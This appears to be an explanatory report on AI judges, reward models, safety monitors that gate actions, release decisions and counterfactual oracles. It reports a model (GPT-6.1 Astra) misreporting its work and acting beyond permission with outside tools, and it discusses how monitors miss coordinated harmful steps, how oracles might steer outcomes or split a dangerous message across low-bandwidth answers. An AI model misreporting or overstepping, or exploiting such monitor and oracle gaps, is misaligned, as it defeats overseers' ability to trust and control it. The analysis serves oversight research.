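The original head made the Qwen policy much wordier and hardly improved its answers. Both policies gave needlessly wordy answers about 15 percentage points less often with the edited head than with the original, and the quality of their answers was equal or higher. The sycophancy result is less certain because it is based on only a few answers, 8 against 4 for one policy and 11 against 3 for the other. The grader was also an AI model, although it was instructed not to reward length or style.

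In a second test, both heads chose from the same 256 answers to each prompt, so any difference in their choices had to come from the heads rather than from randomness in training. For the Qwen policy, the original head's choices averaged 265 words and the edited head's averaged 228, with almost identical quality.

### Five judges and one rubric

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges by using each to train a policy with 4 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, which the judge used to rate every answer the policy wrote. The researchers kept the rubrics and the judges' instructions the same, and tested the resulting policies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, a test of answers about health. They also tried combining two judges.

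| Judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
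| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Training with the best single judge improved the policy about twice as much as training with the worst. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, so its grades could have favoured policies it had helped to train. When the researchers regraded the answers with a model from another family, the rankings were similar and the same combination of judges came first.

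The choice of judge also affected length. The share of the policy's answers that reached 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to 97% after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The trained policy scored 0.322 when it had room for long answers. On a sample of 1,000 prompts with answers cut off at 1,024 tokens, it scored 0.208, below the untrained policy's 0.266. A developer who tested only one of these limits would reach opposite conclusions about this judge depending on which limit they chose.

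Averaging two judges' ratings gave a result between those of the two judges alone. The more successful method added two steps. The first gives more weight to the judge whose rating is more certain. Each judge gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 5, and its weight is 1 / (1 + the variance of that distribution). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4, while the other splits it evenly between 2 and 4. Their average ratings are 4 and 3, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the combined rating is 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a simple average.

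The other step drops disputed answers. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. If the judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers gave that answer the average reward of the undisputed ones, so it had no effect on training. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this removed about 5% of answers and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347.

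Some of these differences may be due to chance. On the sample of 1,000 prompts, dropping 2% of answers lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while dropping 5% raised it to 0.330. This suggests that repeating the same training would also give different scores. The confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. For a science test, the researchers trained each policy five times, and the best combination's lead over the best single judge (0.412 to 0.406) was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that the judge matters, but weaker evidence for any particular way of combining judges.

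A monitor included in the training reward tends to become less accurate at detecting what it was meant to detect. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk. Developers can instead leave the monitor out of the reward and use it to remove bad examples from the training data.

### What a filter removes

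Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 outputs that a developer wants to use for training, and 1% of them are bad. The monitor catches 95% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Deleting the outputs that the monitor flags cuts the share of bad outputs from 1% to about 0.05%. But 84% of the deleted outputs are good, because good outputs are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 1% of good outputs. If 20% of the outputs were bad, about 83% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

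Losing 495 good examples out of 9,900 would do little harm if the monitor's mistakes were random, but they usually have something in common. Suppose the monitor screens for dangerous medical advice, and 600 of the good outputs discuss drug doses. If 480 of the 495 false flags fall on these outputs, discussions of doses drop from 6% of the data to 1.3%. A model trained on the rest may learn to avoid questions about doses, although the developer only wanted to remove dangerous advice. The filter's main effect is therefore to remove harmless answers about doses.

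People could review the 590 flagged outputs and restore the good ones, which takes far less work than reading all 10,000. The bad outputs that the monitor missed are harder to find because only 5 remain among the other 9,410. A random sample of 500 of these would have about a 76% chance of containing none. To learn what the deleted examples would have taught the model, a developer has to train a second model without the filter, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues did with text about AI.

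Liu, Harrington and colleagues point out that filtering out answers on which judges disagree may discard cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss. Training then does not penalize the flagged answer.

### Gates and missing outcomes

A monitor that acts as a gate checks actions an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting files or sending a payment. If the monitor's suspicion score is above a threshold, software blocks the action or holds it for a person to review. The guardrail in the Scientist AI design, a proposal for a predictor without goals of its own, is one such gate.

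When a judge or monitor blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have done harm, so the record of outcomes covers only the actions that were allowed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases receive a label (a known outcome). A self-fulfilling prediction differs in that it does produce an outcome, though a misleading one. For example, a poor prognosis after cardiac arrest often leads doctors to withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prognosis.

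Suppose the monitor from the filter example checks 10,000 actions, of which 100 would do harm. It blocks 590 actions, including 95 of the harmful ones, and allows the other 5. Now suppose that only 5 of the 10,000 actions would do harm, and a useless monitor allows all 5 while blocking 590 harmless ones. The logs have the same totals in both cases, with 590 actions blocked and 5 harmful ones among the 9,410 allowed, so each monitor was right about 99.95% of the actions it allowed. Yet the first monitor prevented 95 harmful actions and the second prevented none.

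Retraining a monitor on logs of the actions it allowed and blocked doesn't correct its false alarms. The allowed actions provide new information about harm it missed, but the blocked ones never ran, so the logs don't show which would have been harmless. If engineers label every blocked action as harmful, retraining teaches the monitor to repeat its false alarms.

One remedy is to let a random sample of the flagged actions go ahead. If software allowed one in ten, about 59 of the 590 would proceed. Of these, 9 or 10 would be expected to do harm with the first monitor and none with the second, a difference easily large enough to tell the two monitors apart. To estimate the total harm that all the flagged actions would have done, engineers would count each sampled outcome ten times, since it had a one-in-ten chance of being observed. Chen, Kash and colleagues use the same weighting to keep forecasters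 honest in decision markets.

Letting a sample of suspicious actions go ahead to see their outcomes is acceptable only if the harm is small or reversible, since some of those actions will be harmful. A coding agent's suspicious file deletion could go ahead on a copy of the system, but a suspicious bank transfer probably should not go ahead at all. For dangerous actions, developers can instead ask people to judge a random sample of the blocked cases. This provides a second verdict rather than an outcome, but it is useful if the reviewers' mistakes differ from the monitor's.

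### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A release check applies to a whole model instead of a single action. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this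 might be unsafe.

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because users liked it. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI instead based its decision on alignment tests, despite the model's greater capability.

Nobody will learn how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have misled its users. This gap matters less than it would for a blocked action, because OpenAI still has the model and can keep testing it. The unwanted behaviour also appeared in the tests, so the decision did not depend only on a forecast. But OpenAI can compare test results with behaviour in public use only for models it releases, and it cannot release a random sample of the models that fail.

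The probability that a passing model is safe depends on what share of the submitted models are safe. Suppose a set of tests passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If half of the submitted models are unsafe, 10% of those that pass will be unsafe, but if 90% are unsafe, half of those that pass will be. Repeated attempts make a pass less reliable. An unsafe model with an independent 10% chance of passing each time has about a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts. Developers who keep changing a model until it passes are optimizing against the tests, which carries the same risk of overoptimization as training a policy against a reward model.

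A verdict can also lead a developer to change the model before releasing it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an outside assessment of a later OpenAI model. SecureBio received access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. An early variant, with the separate filters for biological content switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

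The original finding was accurate, but it stopped being true because OpenAI acted on it. A safety test should lead to such fixes, just as a dropout warning should lead a school to help the student. The perfect score afterwards is weaker evidence than a perfect score on the first attempt would have been, because OpenAI already knew about the failure. Testing the model on new requests of the same kind would better show whether the change affected its behaviour in general.

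### When AI verdicts allocate research

Laboratories may also want AI judges to decide which research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal received separate scores from four researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

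Baig and colleagues found that two researchers' initial scores favored the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. For the test they therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussions, agreed with the researcher's preference in an estimated 77% of these pairs.

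The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Almost all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

If a laboratory used the best model to choose one proposal from each of 100 such pairs, about 60 of the choices would match the confident researcher's. Tossing a coin would match about 50, and asking another researcher would match about 77. The model's improvement over a coin toss would therefore be a little over a third of the second researcher's.

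The model's errors would also be more alike than those of a group of people. Researchers disagreed for many reasons, including misreading a proposal, not knowing about earlier work, and expecting different results from a technique. The models' biases were more regular. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs about different questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the 18 pairs about the same question. A laboratory that relied on one model could repeat the same bias in every funding decision, and applicants would learn to write proposals that suited it.

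Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so agreement with researchers is only a proxy for good judgment about research. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal. One online commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Training can make AI judges better at predicting what scientists prefer. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that existing reward models performed near chance at comparing research ideas for novelty, feasibility and probability of success. A model trained on biologists' ratings agreed with them in 62% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the question, while people agreed with each other in 61%. A judge that predicts scientists' preferences well could still favour the wrong projects if those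 preferences are mistaken.

Selective labels would make those mistakes hard to find, because a laboratory would see results only from the proposals it funded. Funding a random sample of rejected proposals is usually a safe remedy, since most would waste money and time at worst, but it is expensive. The human proposals that served as models for the ones in TASTE each called for one or two researchers for four months and up to $15,000 of computing a month. A laboratory could fund a few rejected proposals at random each year, but it would need many years of results to measure a judge's accuracy precisely.

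## When influence amounts to agency

If a laboratory chose between two research proposals by tossing a coin, the coin would determine which research happened, but nobody would call the coin an agent. An AI judge that made the same choice would have just as much influence. Whether the judge is an agent depends on why it gives the verdicts it does.

A report has influence if a different report would have led to a different outcome. A reporting system is selected for its influence if training or its operators favour it because of the effects of its reports, even if no one notices that this is the reason. The system is an agent if it gives its reports because of the effects they will have.

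The coin has influence, but nobody keeps one coin and discards another because of the research it led to. The simplest learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments were selected for their influence but had no agency, because each was only a pair of stored numbers and could not choose anything. Population-based training favoured the pairs whose first number happened to make the next target easier to predict.

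An agent may also have no influence. Someone who publishes a false forecast to start a bank run is still an agent even if nobody reads it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives the example of the best player at a poker table, who may lose because of bad cards. To judge whether a system is an agent, an observer has to consider what it would do under other conditions as well as what it does.

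### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a firm's influence by how far it could move people by changing its predictions. Suppose a video site has N viewers. For each viewer u, z(u) describes their present behaviour, such as how long they watch, and z_f(u) describes what it would be if the site switched to predictor f. The site's performative power is

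P = sup over f in F of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

F is the set of predictors the site could use, dist is a chosen measure of distance, E is an average over random outcomes, and the sum is over all viewers. The supremum (sup) is the largest average change that any available predictor could cause.

At the first calm bank, a forecast of p makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.5p. The newspaper now publishes the correct forecast, 40%, but it could lower the chance of a run to 20% by publishing 0% or raise it to 70% by publishing 100%. Its performative power over the chance of a run is therefore 30 percentage points, the larger of the two changes. If its editors never let a forecast move by more than ten points, its power is only five points. Performative power also depends on which outcome is measured. A weather forecast has no power over the rain but some power over how many people carry umbrellas.

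The definition of performative power does not mention the firm's goals, and an investigator can estimate it without knowing what those goals are or whether the firm achieves them. High performative power is therefore no evidence of agency, but a firm's performative power limits how much it could gain by steering.

Hardt and colleagues compare a fitted model, which fits existing data best, with a steering model, which is chosen for its score on the data it will itself produce. If no model can move the data by more than P, the data produced by any two models differ by at most 2P. Let L be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. The fitted model does at least as well as the steering model on the existing data. Evaluating each model on the data it produces instead changes its loss by at most 2LP, so the steering model's loss can be at most 4LP lower than the fitted model's.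 For squared error on a yes-or-no event, L is 1. A newspaper that could move the chance of a bank run by at most half a percentage point could therefore reduce its average squared error by at most 0.02 through steering.

Competition weakens the incentive to steer. In one of the paper's models, people choose at random among many firms, so each firm can move only a small share of them. As the number of firms grows, their predictors approach a performatively stable one, even though each firm tries to profit from its influence. If the firms act together, they have a monopoly's power and choose the performatively optimal predictor. Ten newspapers that each reach a tenth of the depositors would have little to gain from steering. But if all ten bought their forecasts from the same AI company, that company would have as much power as a single newspaper that everyone reads.

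Performative power is the largest effect that any available change could have, so the measured effect of one change gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues suggest getting this bound from studies of what happens when a site swaps the items in its top two positions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that if a model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, researchers generally cannot use ordinary records of predictions and outcomes to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Random variation in the predictions solves this problem. Sorting predictions into a few categories can also help, as the risk labels did in the Wisconsin schools.

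### Adapting to a change in influence

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so by heading right it gets the cheese in 70% of trials. If the ice were slippery enough to send it the wrong way three times out of four, and the mouse learned this, it would head left to end up on the right. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block it perfectly, but the rock is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

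Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what the observer includes in it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would keep switching it on in cold weather. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most policies trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because only the training process adapts, not the frozen policy.

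This definition can include forecasters that don't try to change the outcomes they predict. Kenton and colleagues count the critic in reinforcement learning, a model that predicts the reward for each possible action, as an agent because its predictions adapt to keep its error low. A forecaster that engineers keep refitting would qualify for the same reason, with accuracy as its goal.

To separate the two, suppose the calm bank's depositors start reacting against the forecast, so that the chance of a run becomes 0.6 − 0.5p, where p is the forecast. The only correct forecast is still 40%, but raising the forecast now lowers the chance of a run. If engineers refit a forecaster to observed outcomes, it would settle at 40% both before and after the change. A forecaster trained on the scores that follow different forecasts would announce 0% before the change and 42.5% after it, because those forecasts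 have the highest expected quadratic scores. Only the second forecaster adapts to how its forecasts affect the outcome.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly if, among other conditions, every agent makes the best choice available given its effects. The refitted forecaster does not meet this condition, since a forecast of 0% would score better than one of 40% at the original calm bank, so the proof does not show that it is an agent.

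### Choosing between answers that would come true

Heitzig sees the problem as the oracle's discretion in choosing its answer, rather than its influence, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them. Suppose a startup's founder asks an oracle how likely the company is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true once announced. By choosing among them, the oracle makes a decision about the company on grounds that the question did not supply. A capable system could learn to choose forecasts that lead to outcomes it prefers.

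On this account, a system has agency only if several answers are self-consistent and it is free to choose among them. If designers fix the rule for choosing in advance, as in Heitzig's own proposal for reporting sets of probabilities, the oracle still has influence but no agency.

Discretion allows a system to steer but does not show that it does. An oracle that picked one of the three forecasts at random would not be aiming at any outcome. The account also leaves out steering through false reports. The calm bank has only one correct forecast, so a forecaster that falsely announces 0% is not choosing among true answers, but it still steers.

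### Reliably reaching unlikely outcomes

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system that honestly predicts the effects of its answers from one that chooses its answers to bring about a particular effect. Intention is hard to observe, but the paper proposes a behavioural sign of it: the system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach.

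Suppose a newspaper forecasts runs at ten separate banks like the original one, where a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct if announced. A newspaper choosing among these at random would announce 90% for all ten banks about once in 59,000 sets of ten forecasts. If it does this regularly, it probably isn't choosing at random.

The forecaster may still have no aim, because plain retraining, which has none, also leads from a first guess of 65% to 90% at all of these banks. The forecaster's results should therefore be compared with those of plain retraining from the same first guess, not with random choice. Engineers could restart the forecaster from a first guess of 55%. Plain retraining would then end at 10%, so if the forecaster still reached 90%, something else would have to explain it, such as selection for high scores or a search by the forecaster itself.

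This sign is most useful for outcomes that require many coordinated reports. A forecaster that set out to cause a single bank run and succeeded could look exactly like one that had made an unlucky guess.

### Applying the tests to six systems

The table applies the three tests to systems that are trained and used in different ways. The second column shows whether a system adapts to how its reports change outcomes, which is a stricter test than whether it adapts to stay accurate.

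| System | Adapts to how its reports change outcomes? | Chooses among answers that would come true? | Reliably reaches outcomes that unaimed behaviour would rarely reach? | Best candidate for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weather forecast | No | No, because the forecast does not change the weather | No | None |
| Election model refitted each cycle | No, it only follows the results | No, the starting forecast decides | No | The model and its engineers, with accuracy as the goal |
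| Recommender chosen by population-based training | The population does, through selection | Selection can choose among accurate recommenders | The population can, judging by the simplest simulations | The population and the selection rule |
| Frozen reward model | No | No, its scores are fixed | No, but the policy's training does | The training run that uses its scores |
| Reward model refitted with its policy | The pair does | Only if developers select reward models by their results | The pair does | The pair, with the raters and the training algorithms |
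| Monitor with a veto | Depends on its training | It can give answers that nobody can check | Only if its errors form a pattern | Usually the monitor's training process, if anything |

The weather forecast fails every test of agency, however accurate it is and however many people take umbrellas because of it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that a system does not become an agent "merely because it is complex, adaptive, predictive ...".

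The election model may affect turnout, and engineers who refit it after each election will include any such effect in the new version. But they do not compare the results of different forecasts. They would be making that comparison if they published a different version of the model in each of many similar districts and kept the one with the best record. The model could then become part of a system that steers elections, without any change to its code.

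The recommenders learn only to predict clicks, but the selection rule can favour those that have made their audience easier to predict. If users reacted differently to recommendations, the same rule would favour different recommenders. A single recommender taken out of the population and frozen would keep its behaviour but no longer adapt, like the installed thermostat.

Some researchers have proposed rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks, so that it gains nothing by changing people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not work. If engineers trained the user model on past clicks, its predictions already reflect how people changed after seeing recommendations. If people began to react differently, new click data would change the user model, and the recommender trained on it would change too. The recommender would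 still be adapting to its influence on people, even though it is never rewarded for a real click.

Unlike the founder's oracle, a monitor with a veto can block an action so that no outcome can contradict its estimate of the harm. Every estimate above the blocking threshold is therefore equally safe from correction. If engineers rewarded the monitor for its accuracy on the actions it allowed, it could improve its score by blocking actions that were hard to judge, and training would then select for its influence over which actions happen.

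A monitor that is a language model could still be an agent after its weights are frozen. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because it is easy to tell people in ordinary language that the consequences of their behaviour have changed, and they usually change their behaviour in response. A language model can read the same message. Engineers could show a frozen monitor the same action twice, once with a note that a person will review any flagged action and once with a note that a flag will permanently shut down the agent it monitors. Its estimate of how much harm the action would do if allowed should be the same both times. If the estimate consistently changed with the note, the model would be adapting its reports to their consequences without any further training.

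A pattern in a monitor's errors would be another reason to suspect that it has an aim. If its errors were independent, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions would miss all five steps of a harmful plan about once in three million attempts. But a single blind spot could make a monitor with no aim miss all five, so engineers would also need to check whether it flags the same steps when they belong to other plans.

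### How a description becomes an instruction

Reward models are hard to classify because developers use the same scores in two ways. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a similar difference in *Intention* (1957), which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) summarizes. A shopper carries a list of things to buy, while a detective follows and lists what is in the basket. If a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes the list. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

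A reward model starts out like the detective's list. Developers fit it to raters' choices, and when the two don't match, they change the reward model, not the choices. They then freeze the reward model and use its scores to train a policy. A low score now leads to a change in the policy's answers, so the scores work like a shopping list, even though the reward model's parameters haven't changed.

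Errors also carry over when someone acts on a record. If the detective writes "tea" when the shopper took coffee, the list is a bad record, and anyone who shops from it will come home with tea. OpenAI's goblin-favouring reward was only slightly wrong as a description of playful style, but models trained on it kept mentioning goblins.

A frozen reward model guides training without being an agent, much as a shopping list guides a shopper. The training algorithm changes the policy until the scores rise. If developers reversed the sign of every score, the same algorithm would produce a policy that wrote the answers the reward model had rated worst. Training would adapt to the reversed scores, while the reward model itself would keep scoring each answer as it did before.

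When developers keep refitting the reward model to comparisons of its policy's answers, its scores alternate between the two roles. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar pair in reinforcement learning, in which an actor takes whichever action the critic rates most highly. Together, the actor and critic choose actions for the rewards that follow, and a simpler diagram that treats them as one agent shows this. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the world, because the critic's goal is to predict rewards accurately. Refitting likewise ties the reward model's scores to raters' choices, and training adjusts the policy to score highly. If the raters' tastes changed, the reward model and policy would change to match, so together they pursue the raters' approval.

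A published forecast can have both directions of fit at once, meaning that it is adjusted to match events and also influences them. Suppose the newspaper raises its forecast of a run on the calm bank from 30% to the correct 40%, and this raises the chance of a run from 35% to 40%. A record of the forecaster's errors would show that the gap had closed, but not that the chance of a run had also changed.

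### Are only the people agents?

On a deflationary view, none of these systems is an agent, because people take the actions that follow from what the systems report. Depositors withdraw money, officials guarantee deposits and engineers decide which model to keep. A forecast, like a map, is not an agent even if everyone who reads it acts the same way.

Some researchers doubt that goal-directedness is a property anyone could find in a machine. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that it cannot be an objective measure, because it shows only how well a formal model fits the system it models. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this criticism, since the variables their method counts as decisions or goals depend on which variables the modeller includes. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* points out that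 some definitions based on what a system could do count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, which most people would reject. *A Matter of Time* sets a stricter standard by tying goal-directedness to how a system compensates for threats to its own viability. Probably none of the six systems in the table would meet it, since people keep them running.

The deflationary view is right about the weather forecast and the frozen reward model, whose effects can be explained entirely by the people and algorithms that use them. It also keeps responsibility with the people who built and used a system. But it is less able to explain outcomes that nobody involved wanted. In the two-target experiment, rotating the learners between environments almost ended the steering that population-based training had produced. The people and their intentions were the same in both versions, so they cannot explain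 the difference. The steering declined because selection mostly stopped rewarding the learners' influence after the change.

The modeller's choice of variables determines which experiment to run, but the experiment still has a definite result. When the calm bank's depositors start reacting against the forecast, a forecaster either keeps its forecast at 40% or raises it from 0% to 42.5%.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still keep the word "agent" for people. That is reasonable, provided the sceptic does not conclude that good intentions among the people involved will stop the steering. If developers replace a recommender that has learned to narrow its audience but choose its successor by the same selection rule, the replacement will not help for long. They would have to change what the rule rewards.

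## Oracles scored only on answers nobody reads

An answer that nobody reads cannot change what people do, so an oracle cannot raise its score on that answer by steering them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design an oracle that people can still consult. They call it a counterfactual oracle because they reward it for describing a world in which nobody reads its answer. Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but allows only a few possible answers. For both designs, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message would persuade people to release it from their control.

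### How erasure works

Someone asks the oracle about a quantity F that can be measured later, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random device then decides whether to erase the answer. If it does, no person ever sees the answer, but an automated system keeps a copy, waits for the real value of F, and gives the oracle a score S(F, o). Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading the answer.

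The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the device erased the answer and 0 if it did not, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The expected reward is the probability of erasure multiplied by the average score among erased answers. The random device fixes the probability. The answer cannot affect F in the erased cases either, because nobody has read it. The oracle can only raise its expected reward by making o a better estimate, and the best one is the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. An answer that changes readers' behaviour does so only when I is 0, so any gain in accuracy that results is multiplied by zero.

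Suppose a share will be worth $100 on average if nobody reads a forecast, and a published forecast of x dollars makes it worth 30 + 0.8x dollars. The device erases 1% of answers.

| Forecast | Average price if nobody reads it | Average price if people read it | Average penalty for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $110 | 0 |
| $125 | $100 | $130 | 6.25 |
| $150 | $100 | $150 | 25 |

The last column is 1% of the squared difference between the first two. Random price movements would add the same amount to every row. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would do best by announcing $150, the only fixed point. The counterfactual oracle does best by announcing $100, although the price will average $110 once people read the forecast.

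At this rate, the operators need 10,000 questions on average to gather 100 scored answers, and about 11,700 for a 95% chance of doing so. At 30 questions a day, 10,000 would take 11 months, and the last scores would arrive three months later. Erasing 10% of answers would cut the average to 1,000 questions, but people would lose one answer in ten.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the forecast was 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from erased answers. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because a forecast that correctly predicts the profit without publication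 is 23% below the profit after publication. Published forecasts still changed profits, but training never rewarded the network for changing them.

### A short list of permitted answers

A low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list that its designers believe contains nothing dangerous. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among 32 answers carries five. This is meant to leave no room for a persuasive argument or a piece of harmful code. People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. If the oracle has to name the company whose shares will do best over the coming week, its reward could be

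(m − r) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of companies on the list and r is the rank that the chosen company achieves. With 20 companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best, 0.79 for the fifth and 0 for the last.

The list limits how the oracle can use its influence, but the oracle can still gain by using it. If naming a company adds ten percentage points to the weekly change in its share price, and the best share would otherwise have risen 8%, the oracle can earn the full reward by naming any share that would have fallen by less than 2%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would have been the same if the oracle had said nothing, and warn against questions where naming an unlikely answer can make it likely.

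Some questions have no outcome to check unless people arrange one. To choose among research projects, a funder could support the project the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, adapts this to the counterfactual design. The oracle is asked to name the team most likely to beat a random rival, and the funder promises to fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them if the device erases the answer. A hospital that asks whether a treatment works would also have to test the treatment after an erasure, or there would be no result to score the answer against.

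### Concern for later questions

Both designs assume that the oracle chooses each answer only to improve its score on that question. The counterfactual oracle needs this assumption because people read 99% of its answers. Forecasting $105 instead of $100 adds 25 to its squared error if the device erases the answer. But if the higher forecast led people to ask 100 later questions that were each easier by one point, an oracle that also counted those scores would do better overall by giving it. Hudson and Treutlein point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the direction of such steering would depend on which total the oracle optimized. Maximizing total accuracy would favour a rapid stream of easy questions, while minimizing total error would favour no more questions.

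Individually harmless answers from low-bandwidth oracles could add up to a harmful message. Suppose the designers consider five bits safe but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if the designers can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can score only the complete answer, the two oracles could each supply half of a message that neither could send alone.

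Shutting the oracle down after each answer does not guarantee that it ignores later questions. Michaël Trazzi's *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* argues that an intelligent oracle would expect a nearly identical version of itself to face a similar question soon and might want that version to succeed. Others replied in the discussion that developers choose what the oracle maximizes and can limit it to the current reward. But scoring each question separately may not be enough, as population-based training showed. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, one participant gave a simpler example: an algorithm that randomizes a model's parameters after every failure and keeps them after every success also favours parameters that make later questions easy. Hudson and Treutlein note that current methods cannot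 verify that a trained oracle disregards later questions.

### The world in which nobody read the answer

Armstrong concedes in *Contest* that a counterfactual answer might not mean anything real to its readers, because it describes "another world, that we don't inhabit". Heitzig goes further and argues that people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so the premise that they never learn it is false. If the outcome depends on what they believe after reading it, the answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once people have read the answer, and to let the oracle report a set of probabilities.

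The size of the error depends on how strongly people react. If the original bank had a 30% chance of a run without a forecast, publishing 30% would lower the chance to about 25%. The error could be far larger at the bank where regulators guarantee deposits once the forecast reaches 50%. If that bank had a 70% chance of a run without a forecast, publishing 70% would trigger the guarantee and cut the chance to 10%.

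That 70% forecast is off by 60 points, but it gave the regulators the warning they needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. The counterfactual question also has a definite answer at both banks, even though no published forecast can be correct at this one and three can be correct at the original.

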